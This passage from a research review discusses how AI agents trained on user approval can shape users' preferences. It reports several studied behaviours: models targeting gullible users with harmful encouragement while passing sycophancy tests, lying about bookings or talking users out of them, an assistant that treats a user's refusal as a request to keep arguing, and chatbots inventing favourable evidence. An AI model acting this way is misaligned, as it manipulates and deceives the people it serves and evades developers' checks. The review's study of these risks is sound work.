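In a further test of the therapy conversations, only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to identify them from their background descriptions and behaved properly with everyone else. Those descriptions suggested that the users were gullible or overdependent, but the effect didn't depend on that clue. Such targeting is worrying for personal agents because a memory system can supply the same kind of background. The trained model scored about the same as the original on tests for sycophancy and toxicity, so a developer who relied on those tests would have missed the problem.

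Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. Adding ordinary safety data to the training did little to improve the therapy conversations, even when it made up three-quarters of the data. Having another model remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped, but in the booking task the model stopped lying about bookings and instead talked users out of making them, which is harder to detect.

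The experiments show convincingly that training a model on approval can teach it to influence people to get that approval, but they don't show lasting changes in what anyone wants. The therapy and politics users already held the views that the model flattered, and the booking users were deceived. The advice conversations come closest to induced preference change, since the model tipped undecided users towards a harmful action. But Williams and colleagues had arranged for users who took that action to have a good experience and give higher ratings, a set-up they call unrealistic.

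They also don't test slow influence. Most of the training looked only one or two messages ahead. Training that looked up to ten messages ahead was unstable and didn't produce significantly more harm, which Williams and colleagues attribute to the weakness of their training method.

### Why evidence from real users is scarce

Later work has warned about this problem more than it has measured it. The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025 showed that a model trained partly on users' ratings can flatter real users, but not whether the flattery changed their preferences. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) uses the term "preference laundering" for a system that gradually shifts people towards commercially or politically useful wants and then appears merely to serve them. The paper describes this as a risk rather than reporting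 a case of it.

According to *Tailored to you* (2026), research has found that recommender systems can shape people's preferences as well as adapt to them. The paper finds that evidence on personalised language models is still scarce, and that earlier studies either covered short periods or didn't distinguish between ways of personalising.

The usual data can't show whether the agent found a preference or created it. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) points out that repeated choices may reflect earlier exposure, and that a user's next request to an assistant may partly reflect the assistant's previous replies. If John's agent suggests yoga and he then does it every week, he may have liked yoga all along or come to like it by doing it.

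Randomisation could help to distinguish these. HeartSteps already withholds suggestions at random to measure their effect on steps. An agent could avoid some topics with randomly chosen users, and researchers could compare what these users and the others say they want several months later. The comparison would also give a rough estimate of how preferences develop without the agent. Several of the eight objectives require this information, which nobody currently has.

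### Influence within limits

*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) argues that it is a mistake to aim for no influence on users' preferences. People form their preferences partly by acting, using tools and answering questions, so an agent can't just read off finished ones. Research on choice, for example, has found that people often value an option more after choosing it, especially if they had no strong preference before. Any agent that suggests things will therefore affect what its user wants, and the task is to keep that effect within acceptable limits.

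They propose that an agent should try to improve the user's well-being subject to five constraints:

1. **Inner coherence.** It shouldn't set the user's short-term wants, practical goals, identity and values against each other.
2. **Reflective endorsement.** The user should be able to look back at the end without regretting how things went.
3. **Bounded influence.** It shouldn't shift preferences too far or too fast, compared with a chosen baseline.
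4. **Epistemic integrity.** It shouldn't make the user's factual beliefs less accurate where these affect their preferences.
5. **Empowerment under uncertainty.** When it is unsure what the user wants, it should keep their options open.

Alice's case is a hard test for this list. By the end she endorses what happened, so the agent passes on reflective endorsement, which has the same weakness as final reward. It may also pass on coherence, because once she has stopped caring about her health, she no longer feels torn about takeaways. The agent would fail on epistemic integrity if it told her something false about her diet. If it only helped her worry less, most of the protection would have to come from the limit on influence.

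For that limit, Kanwal and Tran measure the distance between the preferences expected with the agent and those expected under the baseline:

Δ(t) = distance(expected θₜ with the agent, expected θₜ under the baseline)

They require that Δ(t) never exceeds a maximum and that its sum over time stays within a budget B. Neither formula works quite as intended. The maximum is meant to limit how fast the user changes, but it limits how far the user can ever be from the baseline, however gradually they get there. The sum counts that distance again at every step, so a lasting change of 1 unit uses up 52 units of budget in a year of weekly steps. An agent that helped someone to enjoy exercise would eventually exceed any fixed budget if the change lasted.

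The choice of baseline matters as much. Kanwal and Tran suggest using minimal intervention as the baseline in some settings and a human tutor in education. They concede that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate when someone's existing preferences reflect harm such as addiction. For example, a smoker who has asked for help quitting wants the agent to move them away from that baseline.

Kanwal and Tran present the framework as a sketch and leave the distance measure, the limits and the baseline open. They fairly criticise ParetoUD for often recommending inaction, but their own framework avoids this only once somebody has decided how much influence is acceptable. The framework is useful mainly as a list of what a designer has to decide. Kanwal and Tran sensibly suggest that requirements should grow with a system's influence. An agent that someone consults every day about their health,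 for example, needs more scrutiny than one that books trains.

### Drift in long conversations

*Alignment Drift in Long-Term Human–LLM Interaction* (Yao, 2026) examines influence that builds up in conversation, without further training. In Yao's example, a worker who has made a serious mistake must send their manager a report by morning. At midnight, they tell their assistant they are too tired to write it. The assistant sympathises, lists their past achievements, offers an outline and keeps returning to the report. When they refuse again, it argues that "you're still here, talking with me", as if staying in the chat meant they wanted to write. They give in, finish the report in half an hour and thank the assistant, which seems to confirm that it was right.

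Yao explains this as a feedback loop:

1. The assistant infers what the user means from the message and everything said before it.
2. It replies in a way that fits this inference, and the reply becomes part of the conversation.
3. Approval and corrections from the user make later replies fit better, so the user shares more.
4. The assistant relies more on its earlier inferences and less on the latest message.

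Yao divides the process into three stages. In the first, the user corrects the assistant often and tells it little. In the second, the assistant seems to understand the user well and needs fewer corrections. In the third, critical stage, corrections stop working because the assistant treats even a refusal as a request for a better way to do the same thing. According to Yao, corrections can slow drift but never reverse it while the conversation continues, because the uncorrected material stays in the record.

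The framework is qualitative, and Yao hasn't tested it in controlled experiments. Parts of it are plausible, given how often the memory systems described earlier kept using entries that the user had since contradicted. The claim that drift can't be reversed goes much further, and there is little reason to accept it yet. A user can still say "forget the report, I'm going to bed", and an assistant may comply.

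Yao also claims that drift would occur even with a perfectly rational user, and calls this minimum "structural drift". *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) supports this claim with a simulation of a user trying to work out whether something is true, such as the claim that vaccines are safe. In each of 100 rounds, the user states an opinion, the chatbot reports a piece of evidence, and the user updates their belief by the rules of probability. With some probability, the chatbot is sycophantic and picks or invents whatever evidence best supports the opinion the user just stated. Otherwise, it reports a randomly chosen piece of true evidence.

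The user starts at 50%, and each item multiplies the odds by 1.5 in one direction or the other. Twelve more items for the false answer than for the true one are therefore enough to make the user 99% sure of it:

1.5¹² ≈ 130, or odds of 130 to 1

Half of the simulated users end up this confident in the false answer if the chatbot is always sycophantic, compared with fewer than 1 in 100 if it is always impartial.

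That comparison undermines the idea of a structural minimum. The simulated user is rational but wrongly believes the chatbot is impartial. When the chatbot really is impartial, the user almost never becomes certain of something false. The spiral comes from sycophancy combined with misplaced trust, and isn't an unavoidable feature of long conversations. When Chandra and colleagues let the user suspect sycophancy and estimate how common it is, false certainty became much rarer. It didn't disappear, even when the chatbot could only select among true facts, so the warning about sycophantic chatbots still applies.

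The simulation also differs from Yao's account of drift, in which replies depend less on the user's latest message and more on the history. In the simulation, the sycophantic chatbot tailors every reply to the opinion the user has just expressed, and the user's belief drifts. That belief concerns a fact, whereas there may be no correct answer to whether Alice should care more about her health or her enjoyment. The result therefore applies to preferences mainly where they depend on facts. For instance, a sycophantic assistant could give Alice only the true findings that make takeaways look harmless.

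Yao mainly advises ending the conversation, or at least comparing answers from several systems. Ending it may not be enough with a personal agent, because its memory can carry old inferences into the next chat. A direct test would be to give an assistant the same refusal with and without the preceding conversation. If Yao is right, the assistant should be more likely to keep arguing when it has the history, and more so as the history gets longer.
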